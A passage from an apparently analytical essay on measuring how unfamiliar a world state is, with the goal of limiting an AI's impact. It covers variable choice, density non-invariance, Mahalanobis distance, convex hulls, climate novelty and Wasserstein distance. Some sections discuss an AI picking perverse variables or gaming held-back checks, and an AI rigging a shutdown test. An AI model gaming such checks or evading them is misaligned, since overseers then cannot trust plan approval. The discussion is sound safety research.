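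Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) calls it absurd and gives several ways to avoid it. One could question how the theorem treats infinity, hold that only a few predicates stand for real properties, or deny that resemblance depends on the number of shared properties. Questioning the treatment of infinity is little help in building a distance measure, because the example above needs only three worlds. The remaining option is to give some properties more weight than others, and that weighting needs a justification.

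The same difficulty appears in predictions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a general theorem that covers both grue emeralds and ugly ducklings.

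### Weather with other basic terms

A measure that uses only a short list of basic variables, and leaves out everything people can construct from them, has a problem too. The philosopher David Miller found it while arguing against attempts to measure how close a scientific theory is to the truth, but his example applies equally well to distance from familiar conditions. The version here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

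Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" makes one error, and "cold, dry, still" makes three. Now call weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The terms "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" can also describe every kind of weather in the example, but in these terms the first forecast makes three errors and the second makes one.

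| Weather | Errors in hot, rainy, windy | Hot? | Minnesotan? | Arizonan? | Errors in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | no | no | no | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | no | yes | yes | 1 |

Logic alone gives no reason to start with one set of terms instead of the other. "Minnesotan" has a more complicated definition if we start with "rainy", but a person who grew up with the new terms could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", which is exactly as complicated.

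Ordinary economic statistics can behave in the same way. Suppose that wages and prices both double in future A, but only prices double in future B. If the variables are the money wage and the price level, two change in A and one in B. If they are the real wage (what the money wage will buy) and the price level, one changes in A and two in B. Economists use both descriptions every day, but an AI that may change at most one variable can bring about only B under the first description and only A under the second.

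Some philosophers think Miller's argument rests on a confusion. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated. A Farewell to Miller’s Argument*, holds that closeness to the truth always depends on a conceptual system, so two systems can give different distances without contradiction. He also accuses Miller of shifting between two assumptions. Miller has to treat the two sets of terms as independent to get different counts, but he has to define "Minnesotan" in terms of "hot" and "rainy" to claim that both sets describe the same weather. Anyone who accepts that definition should translate everything back into the basic terms before counting, and then the counts no longer swap.

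This may well save the concept of closeness, but designers still have to choose the variables. They can translate back into basic terms only after deciding which terms are basic, and the arithmetic doesn't determine whether the money wage or the real wage is basic. An AI also faces this problem, even though its two possible verdicts are logically compatible, because it must either carry out the plan or not.

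### Density depends on the description too

Counting changed variables is crude, and a statistician might prefer to measure how common similar conditions were in the past. This is usually done with probability density, which describes how densely past cases cluster around each value. Many anomaly detection programs learn the density of ordinary cases and flag a new case where the density is low.

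Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how much the result depends on the variables. Let f be an invertible change of variable, meaning that one can always recover the old value x from the new value f(x). For a single variable, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

With several variables, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant replaces |f′(x)|. It is the factor by which f scales volume near x. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

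Suppose a country's death rate has varied between 12.5 and 50 a year per 1,000 people, with every value in that range equally common. If the size and age structure of the population stay constant, life expectancy is 1,000 divided by the death rate, so it has varied between 80 and 20 years. Measured by death rate, the healthiest and deadliest conditions have the same density. Switching to life expectancy divides each density by the slope |f′|, which is 1,000 divided by the square of the death rate. The slope is 6.4 at the healthy end and 0.4 at the deadly end, so a life expectancy of 80 has a sixteenth of the density of a life expectancy of 20. An anomaly detector could therefore flag the healthiest condition when it uses life expectancy but not when it uses the death rate, even though the two statistics contain the same information.

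Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of variable can produce almost any scores at all. Choose a score s(x) for every point, continuous and never below some fixed positive number. Then define the new variable as

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt.

The transformation's slope at x is p(x)/s(x). Dividing the old density by this slope gives s(x), the chosen score. With several variables, it is enough to transform one of them this way and leave the rest unchanged. The proof assumes that the density is positive everywhere in a convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If s equals 1 everywhere, all points get the same score, so the detector cannot flag any of them as unusual.

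Requiring the data to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't help much. With two or more variables, Le Lan and Dinh can still exchange the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Better data wouldn't solve the problem either. When image models trained on one collection of pictures failed to recognize a very different collection as unusual, several researchers blamed errors in the estimated densities, but the proofs apply even when the program has the true density.

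Some descriptions are still better than others, despite the proofs. Designers are unlikely to choose the perverse variables by accident, because someone has to construct them deliberately. The bigger risk is an AI that chooses or learns its own variables while also trying to get a plan approved. Le Lan and Dinh warn that bad actors could use their construction to manipulate anomaly detectors. People should therefore fix the variables before the AI starts planning, and should be suspicious if it later suggests better ones.

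Some statistics stay the same when the variable changes. The share of years with a death rate below 15 equals the share with a life expectancy above 66.7, so percentile cut-offs at corresponding ends of the two ranges flag the same years. But someone still has to choose the intervals, and with many variables there are countless ways to divide the possibilities. Le Lan and Dinh see the need to choose as an advantage because it forces people to state their choice openly. They also favor dividing the density of normal cases by the density of a specified class of abnormal ones, since the stretching factor from a change of variable then cancels. To do this for world states, people would have to describe how abnormal worlds are distributed.

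### Reasons to prefer some variables

"Hot" seems a better variable than "Minnesotan", perhaps because it picks out a real feature of nature. Some philosophers believe that certain properties are more natural than others, and one of them, David Armstrong, thought that mature science would identify these properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives mass and the more abstract terms of string theory as possible examples.

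That view may well be right, but the most fundamental variables of physics are a poor choice for a distance measure. They describe particles and fields, and chaos changes nearly all of their values. They also don't directly describe conditions such as loneliness or debt.

Peter Gärdenfors offers a more human account, suggesting that natural properties form convex regions in a space of qualities, so that anything between two hot days is also hot. "Minnesotan" fails this test in a space of heat, rain and wind, because it includes hot, rainy days and cold, dry ones but not the days in between. In the space built from Miller's other terms, however, "rainy" fails instead, so the test works only if people first agree on the space. Psychologists could try to find out which space people use, but the choice would then depend on human minds and not on nature alone.

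Armstrong and Levinstein run into the same problem when they ask whether an AI could learn what low impact means in one situation and apply it in another. Their example of a bad concept is "if ¬X, nothing happens, if X, a nuclear war starts". This concept fits every case where X has not occurred, but is disastrous when X occurs. They would like to rule out such concepts because they are artificial, but they report no easy way to separate them from natural ones.

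A more practical suggestion is to choose variables that predict many others. The average temperature of a room predicts whether butter will melt and whether people will want coats, while the speed of one molecule predicts almost nothing. Similarly, a country's income per person is a fair guide to its diet, schooling and child mortality. This is a strong reason to prefer "hot" to "Minnesotan" in practice, because more of what people notice about a day depends on its heat than on whether heat and rain go together. Someone still has to list the things worth predicting, but many quite different lists would favor the same variables.

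Choosing variables by their predictive power has two weaknesses, and both matter most in strange worlds. First, the relationships that make a variable useful may not hold there. If machines produced nearly everything for a few owners, income per person could be very high but predict little about how most people ate. Second, a variable that has never changed cannot help predict differences between past years, so a method that selects good predictors will leave it out. The air has contained about 21 percent oxygen throughout recorded history, and everyone has had a biological body. Such a method could omit both, even though a large change in either would be an extreme departure from familiar conditions. Designers therefore need to add these constants by hand.

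Another way to choose variables is to ask what people care about. In the example of wages and prices, most people care more about what their pay will buy than about the number on the payslip, so the real wage belongs in the description. The same test explains why the description can leave out the temperature of Venus.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a formal version that takes a large set of utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every possible world, and measures how much each function's expected value depends on whether people switched on the AI. An AI could assemble the set by picking functions likely to include everything humans may care about. If none of the expected values changes much, the AI has a low impact on what matters to people.

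Choosing the variables brings human values back in, although the purpose of measuring distance was partly to avoid having to specify them. But the choice requires much less than a full account of what is good. People who disagree about whether a society should have more religion or less can agree that religious life belongs in its description. They do not need to say which direction is better, or how much of one thing would make up for a loss of another.

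A list of concerns can still leave out something important. A committee writing one in 1850 would probably have included wages, harvests and church attendance, but not the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Using every possible description would not fix this, because all worlds would then be equally similar, by Watanabe's theorem. A better precaution is to keep a moderate number of descriptions written by people with different interests, and to look more closely at any plan that is far from the familiar under even one description. This will produce more false alarms, but each will involve a variable that somebody had a reason to include.

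### Variables held back as a check

Goodhart's law applies to any variable in an AI's objective, however carefully people chose it. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes leaving some variables out of the objective and using them only to check the finished plan. The idea comes from machine learning, where engineers test a model on validation data kept out of its training. If the model has merely picked up quirks of its training data, it does badly on the test.

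Holding back part of the description as a test works only if people describe what they want in more detail than the AI needs. In the main example, an AI must copy a strawberry exactly, down to its cells. The objective covers how the copy looks to a camera, the chemical composition of each tiny piece of it, and no difference in the world outside the room. People hold back the number, types and locations of the cells, a ban on self-copying nanomachines, and forecasts of quantities such as world population and the amount of living matter within 100 kilometers. If a plan passes these checks too, although the AI never tried to pass them, that is good evidence that the plan does what people meant. If the plan fails, people need to rewrite the objective.

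For an everyday task, the objective might be to have hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The checks could include how much water and energy the building uses, whether there are any loud noises, and how many people are in the house.

A made-up example shows why it matters to keep the checks out of the objective. Suppose 3,200 possible plans exploit a gap in the task description, and each of five checks independently catches half of them. Then 1 in 32, or 100 plans, get past all five. An AI that picks an exploiting plan without regard to the checks has about a 3 percent chance of picking one of these. An AI that includes the checks in its objective can search for one directly.

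People can also spoil the checks by revising the objective until some plan passes, which in effect is training on the validation data. In the example, if every revision still leads to an exploiting plan chosen without regard to the checks, the chance that at least one of 20 such plans passes is about 47 percent.

The most serious weakness, which *Detect Goodhart and shut down* acknowledges, is that an AI that knows about the checks may treat them as an obstacle. The paper proposes giving the AI a conditional goal: pursue the task if the objective is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down. To find out which applies, the AI works out the plan it would make if the task were its only goal, then tests that plan against the variables held back. During this step it must reason as if it would carry out the plan at once, without a check. The designers can also make the AI value shutting down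 more than continuing, so that if it does rig the test, it rigs it in favor of shutting down.

A commenter doubted that an agent with preferences about the outcome could leave the test alone. The proposer answered that people don't tamper with their own medical tests, even when they hope for a particular result, because they need to know the truth before deciding what to do. The commenter replied that the truth is useful to an AI in this way only if the AI already wants what people really want. The proposer responded that the conditional goal gives the AI a use for the result even when the task is badly described. The scheme has only a rough formal sketch, and whether anyone could build such a goal into an advanced AI remains open.

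Another commenter worried that the checks would block good ideas along with bad ones, since people call a surprising solution clever when they like it and a loophole when they don't. This criticism is fair for some of the proposed checks. The coffee example requires the AI to use the kettle in the kitchen, which would rule out a good cup made with a saucepan. By the end of the discussion, participants broadly agreed that a check should concern something people actually want, not just what they expect a solution to look like. For a plan to cure cancer, the number of people alive and the time that families spend together would be reasonable variables to hold back. The number of working oncologists would be a poor choice, because a good cure would leave many of them without patients and trigger the check.

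## Variables one at a time and in combination

Suppose the chosen variables include income per person and life expectancy. These have mostly risen and fallen together, since richer societies tend to have better food and medicine. A rich society whose members usually die at forty would be very strange, even though some past societies were that rich and many others had lives that short. A measure that compares each variable only with its own past values will miss how unusual the combination is.

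### The range test

A range test checks the variables one at a time. A world state w passes if, for every variable i,

lowest value of i in the reference set ≤ wᵢ ≤ highest value of i in the reference set.

A state has single-variable novelty if it fails the range test, meaning that at least one value is outside its familiar range. A state has combination novelty if every value is within its familiar range but the values have never occurred together. The range test cannot detect combination novelty. *Predicting to new environments* (2012), a paper on models of where species can live, warns that researchers tend to overlook such combinations.

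Many people set the limits of a variable's familiar range at two standard deviations on either side of its past mean, rather than at its highest and lowest past values. The standard deviation measures how far past values usually lie from their mean. If the variable follows a bell curve, about 95 percent of its past values fall within these limits. It also helps to standardize each variable by subtracting its past mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardized income of 1.5, for example, is one and a half standard deviations above the past mean.

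A society's state can be written as a pair of numbers, income first and life expectancy second. The rich society with short lives might be (1.5, −1.5), which passes the range test at two standard deviations. A society at (3, 3), richer and longer-lived than almost any before it, fails on both variables.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published a distance in 1936 that takes the combination into account:

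D(w) = √[(w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ)].

Here μ is the list of past means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For two standardized variables x and y with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose income and life expectancy, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, have a correlation of 0.9. For the state (1.5, −1.5), the squared Mahalanobis distance D² is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45, so D is about 6.7. For (3, 3), D² is (9 − 16.2 + 9) / 0.19, or about 9.5, so D is about 3.1.

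The gap between the two variables helps explain these results. With a correlation of 0.9, the variables nearly always move together, so the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.45. In the rich society with short lives, the gap is 3, or 6.7 standard deviations. In the other society, the gap is zero and only the sum of the variables is unusual. Sums vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.95, so a sum of 6 is 3.1 standard deviations.

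| Society | State | Range test | Distance if ρ = 0 | Distance if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, long lives | (1.5, 1.5) | pass | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rich, short lives | (1.5, −1.5) | pass | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Very rich, very long lives | (3, 3) | fail | 4.2 | 3.1 |

This distance doesn't measure how bad a state is either. A poor society with long lives, at (−1.5, 1.5), also has a distance of 6.7, and a ruined society whose people die young, at (−3, −3), has the same distance as the flourishing one, 3.1.

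### Convex hulls and what-if questions

Another way to test combinations is to ask whether a new state is a mixture of old ones. The convex hull of the past states r₁, …, rₙ contains every w that someone can write as

w = λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ,

where no λ is negative and the λs add up to 1. With one variable, the hull is the stretch between the lowest and highest past values. With two, it is the polygon that a rubber band would make if it snapped tight around the points. Every state inside the hull passes the range test based on highest and lowest values, but a state can pass that test and still lie outside the hull, as the rich society with short lives probably does.

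The hull treats any mixture of familiar conditions as familiar, which is sometimes wrong. In some countries nearly everyone drives on the left, and in others nearly everyone drives on the right. A country where half the drivers used each side would be inside the hull, even though it would be unlike any of these countries.

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) brought the hull into political science, where researchers use statistical models to answer what-if questions. These models produce predictions even for conditions far outside their data. For example, a model that estimates that one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income will also predict that fifty more years add $50,000. Computing the whole hull is impractical with many variables, so King and Zeng devised a method that checks in seconds whether a single point lies inside it.

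They applied it to the effects of democracy, which their field had studied for half a century. Their data covered 5,814 country-years (one country in one year), each a full democracy or an autocracy. The variables were form of government, trade, infant mortality, population density, the share of people in the military and the effectiveness of the legislature. For each country-year, they switched democracy to autocracy or the reverse and left everything else unchanged. Only 28.4 percent of the resulting cases were inside the hull. A separate analysis looked at changes to and from partial democracy.

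| Imagined change | Country-years | Inside the hull | Share of the data nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% |

The last column uses a version of Gower's distance. For each variable, it takes the difference between two cases as a share of that variable's whole range, and then averages these shares. Two cases count as "nearby" if this average is at most 0.1. An imagined case inside the hull can still have few real cases near it, which the hull test doesn't detect.

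The results for individual cases were much as a historian would expect. A Poland that returned to autocracy in 1990 was inside the hull, since the records contained autocracies that otherwise resembled it. An autocratic Canada and a fully democratic Saudi Arabia, both in 1996, were outside it.

King and Zeng also prove something that bears directly on Steiner's models of human values, which agree in ordinary conditions and diverge in strange ones. Take any two models g₁ and g₂ that give about the same answer at a central point x* in the data. If neither changes by more than L₁ or L₂ per unit of distance, then at any other point x

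|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · |x − x*|, approximately.

The proof doesn't depend on what the models predict, so g₁ and g₂ could be two accounts of how much a person would value a world. If each account's rating can change by at most 3 points per unit of distance, the two can differ by at most 6 points at a distance of 1 and 60 points at a distance of 10. This supports staying close to the familiar, but the bound gives only the maximum disagreement. Two accounts may agree about a very distant world, and they may disagree about a close one if their ratings change steeply.

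The hull test was criticized as too strict. Sambanis and Michaelides proposed alternative measures in 2008. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng replied that these measures rely on assumptions that nobody can test with observational data, but conceded that their own tests may be too conservative if the assumptions hold. Such assumptions seem hard to justify for human values.

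### What happens with a hundred variables

All three tests are easy to use with two variables but become less useful as the list grows. Suppose a society tracks 100 independent variables, and a range test requires each to lie in the central 95 percent of its past values. An ordinary state passes on every variable with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. On average, five variables are out of range by chance alone. Real variables are correlated, which raises the probability of passing, but a long list will still make many ordinary years count as new.

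Widening the ranges until an ordinary state passes 95 percent of the time lets each variable stray about 3.5 standard deviations from its mean, so a change of 3 standard deviations in any of them would go unnoticed. Another method is to count the variables outside their original ranges and reject a state only when there are more than ten, which happens in about 1 percent of ordinary states. This method would accept a world with no oxygen if the other 99 variables were normal.

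Mahalanobis distance grows with the number of variables too. With one variable, 68 percent of ordinary states lie within a distance of 1 from the mean, and with two variables, 39 percent do. *Effects of dimensionality on distance and probability density in climate space* (2014), a research blog post, describes a climate map of the Pacific Northwest on which this effect made places that should have closely matched a reference climate come out surprisingly far from it. The post then compares each year from 1951 to 2010 in the reference climate with the average of those years. In ten dimensions, none of the years lies within a distance of 1 from that average.

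An ordinary state typically lies about √d from the mean, where d is the number of dimensions. With 100 variables that distance is 10, so a cut-off of 3 would exclude essentially every year anyone has lived through. Dividing by √d corrects for this but not for dilution, in which a large change in one variable is hidden by ordinary variation in the others. If one of 100 variables is four standard deviations from its mean and the rest are ordinary, the squared distance averages 115 instead of 100, and about one ordinary state in seven exceeds 115.

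Measuring distance to the nearest past state instead of to the mean has the same problem. With 100 independent variables and sixty ordinary past years, a new ordinary year is typically about 12 units from the nearest past year and 16 from the farthest, so the nearest is not much closer than the rest. Statisticians call such problems the curse of dimensionality.

The convex hull of past data degrades most as a measure of familiarity when the number of variables grows. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional cube, the region where every coordinate is in the middle 90 percent of its range holds only 0.003 percent of the volume. A new point is therefore almost always near the edge in some direction and farther out in that direction than all earlier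 points, which puts it outside their hull.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, turned this into a claim about machine learning. Researchers had commonly said that neural networks work well when they interpolate, meaning that new inputs fall inside the hull of the training data, and badly when they extrapolate. Balestriero and colleagues argued that with more than 100 dimensions, interpolation almost never happens. They cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points scattered evenly in a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point is almost sure to fall outside the hull unless the number of earlier points exceeds

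2^(d/2) / d.

The theorem describes a limit, but taken at face value for d = 100 it calls for about 11 trillion points.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, using a network trained on ImageNet to turn each image into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers at random, 90 percent of new ImageNet images fell inside the hull of the million training images. With 20 numbers, 26 percent did, and with 30, only 1 percent. Yet such networks recognize new images very well, so they concluded that being outside the hull doesn't predict failure.

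Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed half of this. He used a second network to compress the activity in the last hidden layer of several networks into the fewest dimensions that could describe it. The number was low, and lower for better models. Most test images lay inside the hull in the compressed space. So whether a network interpolates depends on how the data are described, as density did for Le Lan and Dinh. But Bonnasse-Gahot agreed with Balestriero and colleagues that hull membership did not seem to be the relevant criterion.

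Applied to world states, the 2021 result implies that if people describe their lives in enough detail, every new day lies outside the hull of all earlier days. This is reassuring, because people manage anyway, but it also means the hull cannot distinguish next Tuesday from the galaxy of computers replaying one happy thought. The result is also weak evidence about inputs of a really different kind, such as strange worlds. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they were ordinary pictures that happened to lie outside the hull.

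### No-analog climates

Ecologists and climate scientists have worked on the same problem with far better data. They train models on where a species lives now and use them to predict where it could live later. Some future climates, called novel or no-analog climates, have no match in the records.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Climate-Dissimilarity Dataset* separates three comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first measures how much each place changes from its own past. The second identifies novel climates by comparing each future climate with its closest match anywhere in the twentieth century. The third identifies disappearing climates by comparing each twentieth-century climate with its closest match anywhere in the future. These comparisons can give very different results. *Novel and disappearing climates in the global surface ocean* found that only 3.7 percent of the ocean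 surface in 2000 was even moderately novel compared with 1800, while 12.4 percent of the surface in 1800 had a climate that had moderately disappeared by 2000.

A measure for societies could easily miss the disappearance of ways of life. Suppose an AI makes every village in the world resemble one pleasant village in Portugal. No village ends up in a novel condition, because the Portuguese village already existed, but nearly every other way of living in a village is gone.

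*Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) describes a tool that scores novelty in single variables separately from novelty in their combinations. According to the manual page for *r.exdet*, a version of the tool in the free mapping program GRASS GIS, the first score adds up how far each variable lies outside its past range, and is zero if none does. An older method used only the variable furthest outside its range. If the first score is zero, the second uses Mahalanobis distance to look for new combinations, and any value above 1 counts as new.

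The tool also reports which variable is most responsible. For a new combination, this is the variable whose removal shrinks the Mahalanobis distance by the largest percentage. In the example of income and life expectancy, removing either one cuts the distance of (1.5, −1.5) from 6.7 to 1.5, so they are equally responsible and the problem is their combination. This would be useful to people reviewing an AI's plan, because they could ask about a particular combination instead of arguing over a total.

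The number of variables still affects the Mahalanobis part. Mahony (2017), in *Detecting novel climates in projections of 21st century terrestrial ecosystem change*, developed a measure called sigma dissimilarity that corrects for it. Like Hawkins and colleagues' ratio, it takes normal year-to-year variation as its unit. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the new climate from the mean of the reference years.
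2. Find what percentage of ordinary years would lie closer to the mean. If the variables follow bell curves, the squared distance follows the chi-square distribution for that number of variables, which gives the percentage.
3. Express the percentage as the number of standard deviations that would be equally rare for a single variable.

A score of 2 sigma then always means about the 95th percentile. It corresponds to a Mahalanobis distance of 2 with one variable, 2.5 with two and 4.0 with eight. In the earlier example, the very rich society with very long lives scores about 2.6 sigma and the rich one with short lives about 6.4. Very high scores are less reliable because they depend on the far tail of the bell curve, where there are no data.

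*Wetter summers can intensify departures from natural variability in a warming climate* (Mahony and Cannon, 2018) uses the measure to find how much novelty a range test misses. The paper compares climates with past variability because people developed their knowledge of ecosystems within that range and may not know how to respond outside it, a reason that resembles the alignment advice. Summers in Newcastle, Australia, have been either hot and dry or cool and wet, with a correlation of −0.7 between temperature and rainfall. In one projection the city becomes warmer and wetter, an unfamiliar combination, even though temperature and rainfall each stay within their past ranges.

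Mahony and Cannon then examined six global climate models and counted how many years in each thirty-year period exceeded 2 sigma. On an average of 23 percent of the land (9 to 34 percent, depending on the model), the joint measure exceeded that threshold in over six more years than temperature or rainfall alone did in at least one thirty-year period. The effect was substantial only where the correlation between temperature and rainfall was stronger than −0.5 and the climate moved across the usual pattern instead of along it. New combinations may also do harm of their own. Mahony and Cannon mention a fungal blight of pine plantations whose outbreaks researchers have linked to unusually warm, wet weather in many regions.

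*Multivariate climate departures have outpaced univariate changes across global lands* (Abatzoglou, Dobrowski and Parks, 2020) uses records from 1958 to 2017, which helps because models can be wrong about correlations. It treats the first thirty years as familiar and combines four variables: the temperatures of the warmest and coldest months, the amount of water that evaporates from land and plants, and the additional amount that would evaporate if there were enough water. Typical joint departures grew by 0.78 sigma over the sixty years, about three times as fast as departures in single variables. The share of land with joint departures beyond 2 sigma rose from about 5 percent to about 30 percent.

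Part of that rise comes from the method. When Abatzoglou and colleagues applied it to 500 simulated years of a climate with no human influence, joint departures still grew by an average of 0.24 sigma over sixty years. One reason is that thirty years is a small sample, which makes later years look more unusual than they are. Most of the observed increase remains after accounting for this artificial growth, but the artificial part is nearly a third of the trend, so the measure needs to be used with care.

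There is some evidence that distance predicts where models fail. Roberts and Hamann (2012) used climate to predict past vegetation types and compared the results with 1,460 records of ancient vegetation. Errors were closely correlated with how much the climate differed from today's. However, accuracy was higher for 6,000 years ago than for the present, and fell rapidly further back towards the last ice age, so distance is at best a rough guide to error.

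### Few past worlds

Climate scientists can simulate more years when the records are too short. For one of their models, Mahony and Cannon pooled five simulated histories of 156 years each, which gave them 780 reference years for just two variables. The world as a whole has had only one history, and nobody can simulate human society well enough to generate more reference years.

Joint measures need a lot of data. With 100 variables, they must account for 4,950 correlations. With 100 or fewer past states, Mahalanobis distance is undefined, because the past states don't vary in some direction and the formula divides by that variation. The hull fails at a similar point. Two past states make a line, three make a triangle, and thirty make a shape of at most 29 dimensions, which has no volume in a 100-dimensional space. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull "ultimately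 useless" when the variables outnumber the observations.

Estimated distances can be badly wrong when there are few past states relative to the number of variables. With 20 variables and 30 independent past states, an ordinary new state has an average squared distance of about 75, when it should be 20. Even two variables are hard with very few past states. If ten past states show a correlation of 0.9, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.976, so the distance of (1.5, −1.5) could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 14.

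Treating each country in each year as a separate case gives a larger sample, such as the 5,814 country-years in King and Zeng's data. But Canada in 1996 was nearly the same as Canada in 1995, so the sample contains far fewer than 5,814 independent observations. Pooling countries also doesn't enlarge the effective sample for conditions that are the same everywhere at a given time, such as the composition of the atmosphere.

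Using fewer variables helps, provided that people choose which ones to drop. The standard automatic method, principal component analysis, is dangerous here because it replaces the variables with new ones, called components, and keeps only those along which past cases varied most. For income and life expectancy, the main component is their sum, which accounts for 95 percent of the variation. A statistician who keeps only that component gives the rich society with short lives a score of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, the historical average. Everything new about this society was in the discarded component, the gap between income and life expectancy. The same problem occurs with real data. The 2014 blog post reports many false matches from keeping a single component. Abatzoglou and colleagues found that on 22 percent of the world's land, the last of their four components accounted for most of the increase in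 joint departures.

Testing variables in small groups is safer than testing them all jointly because there are fewer correlations to estimate. If 100 variables are sorted into 20 groups of five, with a joint test for each group, there are only 200. The cut-off must allow for running 20 tests, since an ordinary state would pass all of them only 36 percent of the time if each had a 5 percent false alarm rate. Grouping misses new combinations of variables from different groups, so income and employment should be in the same group if a society of rich people without jobs is among the possibilities that matter.

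Knowing what causes what can make up for some of the missing data. King and Zeng point out that many of their counterfactuals are far from the historical data because they change democracy while holding everything else fixed, including things that democracy affects. They suggest asking about changes that occur together, such as more democracy along with higher income. An AI that minimizes Mahalanobis distance has a similar incentive to let related variables change together. If it raises income to 2 and holds life expectancy at 0, the distance is 4.6, but if it lets life expectancy rise to 1.8, the distance is only 2. A joint measure therefore weakens the incentive to freeze everything that a good change would naturally improve, which was a concern raised on Arbital.

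The same arithmetic can also reward an AI for doing harm. Suppose that in the past income had a correlation of 0.9 with coal smoke. An AI that makes people rich with clean energy produces the state (2, 0), at a distance of 4.6. By adding smoke that nobody needs, it can reduce the distance to 2. To prevent this, people have to build into the measure the fact that wealth required energy, not smoke, so that a world with wealth and without smoke is no cause for alarm. They know enough to do this for coal, but for many other pairs, such as wealth and small families, social scientists still argue over which causes which.

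There is far more data on individual people than on societies. A census of ten million households is large enough to estimate all 4,950 correlations among 100 variables, and to identify a household whose combination of income, health and work is new. But checking each household separately would not identify a country where every household was rich as unusual, as long as there had been rich households before.

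## Totals, averages and distributions across people

A measure that describes a whole population has to combine data about its members, and the method used can determine whether a change looks large or small. For example, ten people might have daily incomes of 2, 2, 2, 5, 8, 12, 20, 30, 50 and 90 dollars, with a poverty line of 3 dollars. One plan for ending poverty raises the three lowest incomes to 3 dollars and leaves the others unchanged. Another pools all the income and gives each person 22.10 dollars.

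The first plan raises the mean income from 22.1 to 22.4 dollars. The second leaves the mean the same, even though it changes all ten incomes and takes 67.90 dollars a day from the richest person. If mean income were the only variable, the first plan, though gentler, would count as the larger departure from the present.

### How far a distribution moves

The mean is an aggregate measure, which gives one figure for the whole population. A distributional measure compares how incomes are spread across people, and a common choice is the Wasserstein distance. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) describes it in terms of transporting mass from one distribution to another. If ten markers on a line show the ten people's old incomes, the distance is the least total movement needed to bring the markers to the new incomes, divided by ten.

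With a single variable, matching the poorest with the poorest, the second poorest with the second poorest and so on is always a cheapest way. If x₁ to xₙ are the old incomes in rising order and y₁ to yₙ are the new ones in rising order, the formula in *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) reduces to

W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

The first plan moves three people by 1 dollar each, so the distance is 3/10, or 0.3. The second moves the three poorest by 20.10 dollars each, the richest by 67.90 and the other six by between 2.10 and 27.90. The total is 207.40 dollars, so the distance is about 20.7, which is 69 times the first plan's distance.

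Yet the first plan cuts the poverty rate from 30 percent to zero. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves an identity that helps explain the contrast. If a curve shows, for every income, the share of people who have that much or less, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the old curve and the new one. Under the first plan, the curve drops from 30 percent to zero between 2 and 3 dollars and stays the same everywhere else, so the area is 0.3 × 1. The poverty rate is the height of the curve just below the poverty line, so it can fall to zero even when the area between the curves is small.

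The distance also depends on the scale people use for income. In dollars, doubling the richest person's income moves the distribution by 9, thirty times as far as lifting the three poorest people out of poverty. But an extra dollar matters much more to someone who has $2 than to someone who has $90, so economists often use the logarithm of income, which treats equal percentage changes as equal. On that scale, lifting the three poorest moves the distribution by 0.12, farther than doubling the richest income, which moves it by 0.07. The healthiest death rate similarly looked common or rare depending on how people recorded it.

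A more general version of the formula raises each difference to a power t before averaging, then takes the t-th root of the result. Higher powers give more weight to large changes that affect few people. If the richest of ten people gains 10 dollars, the distance is 1 when t = 1, the same as if all ten gained 1 dollar each. When t = 2, the distance is about 3.2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

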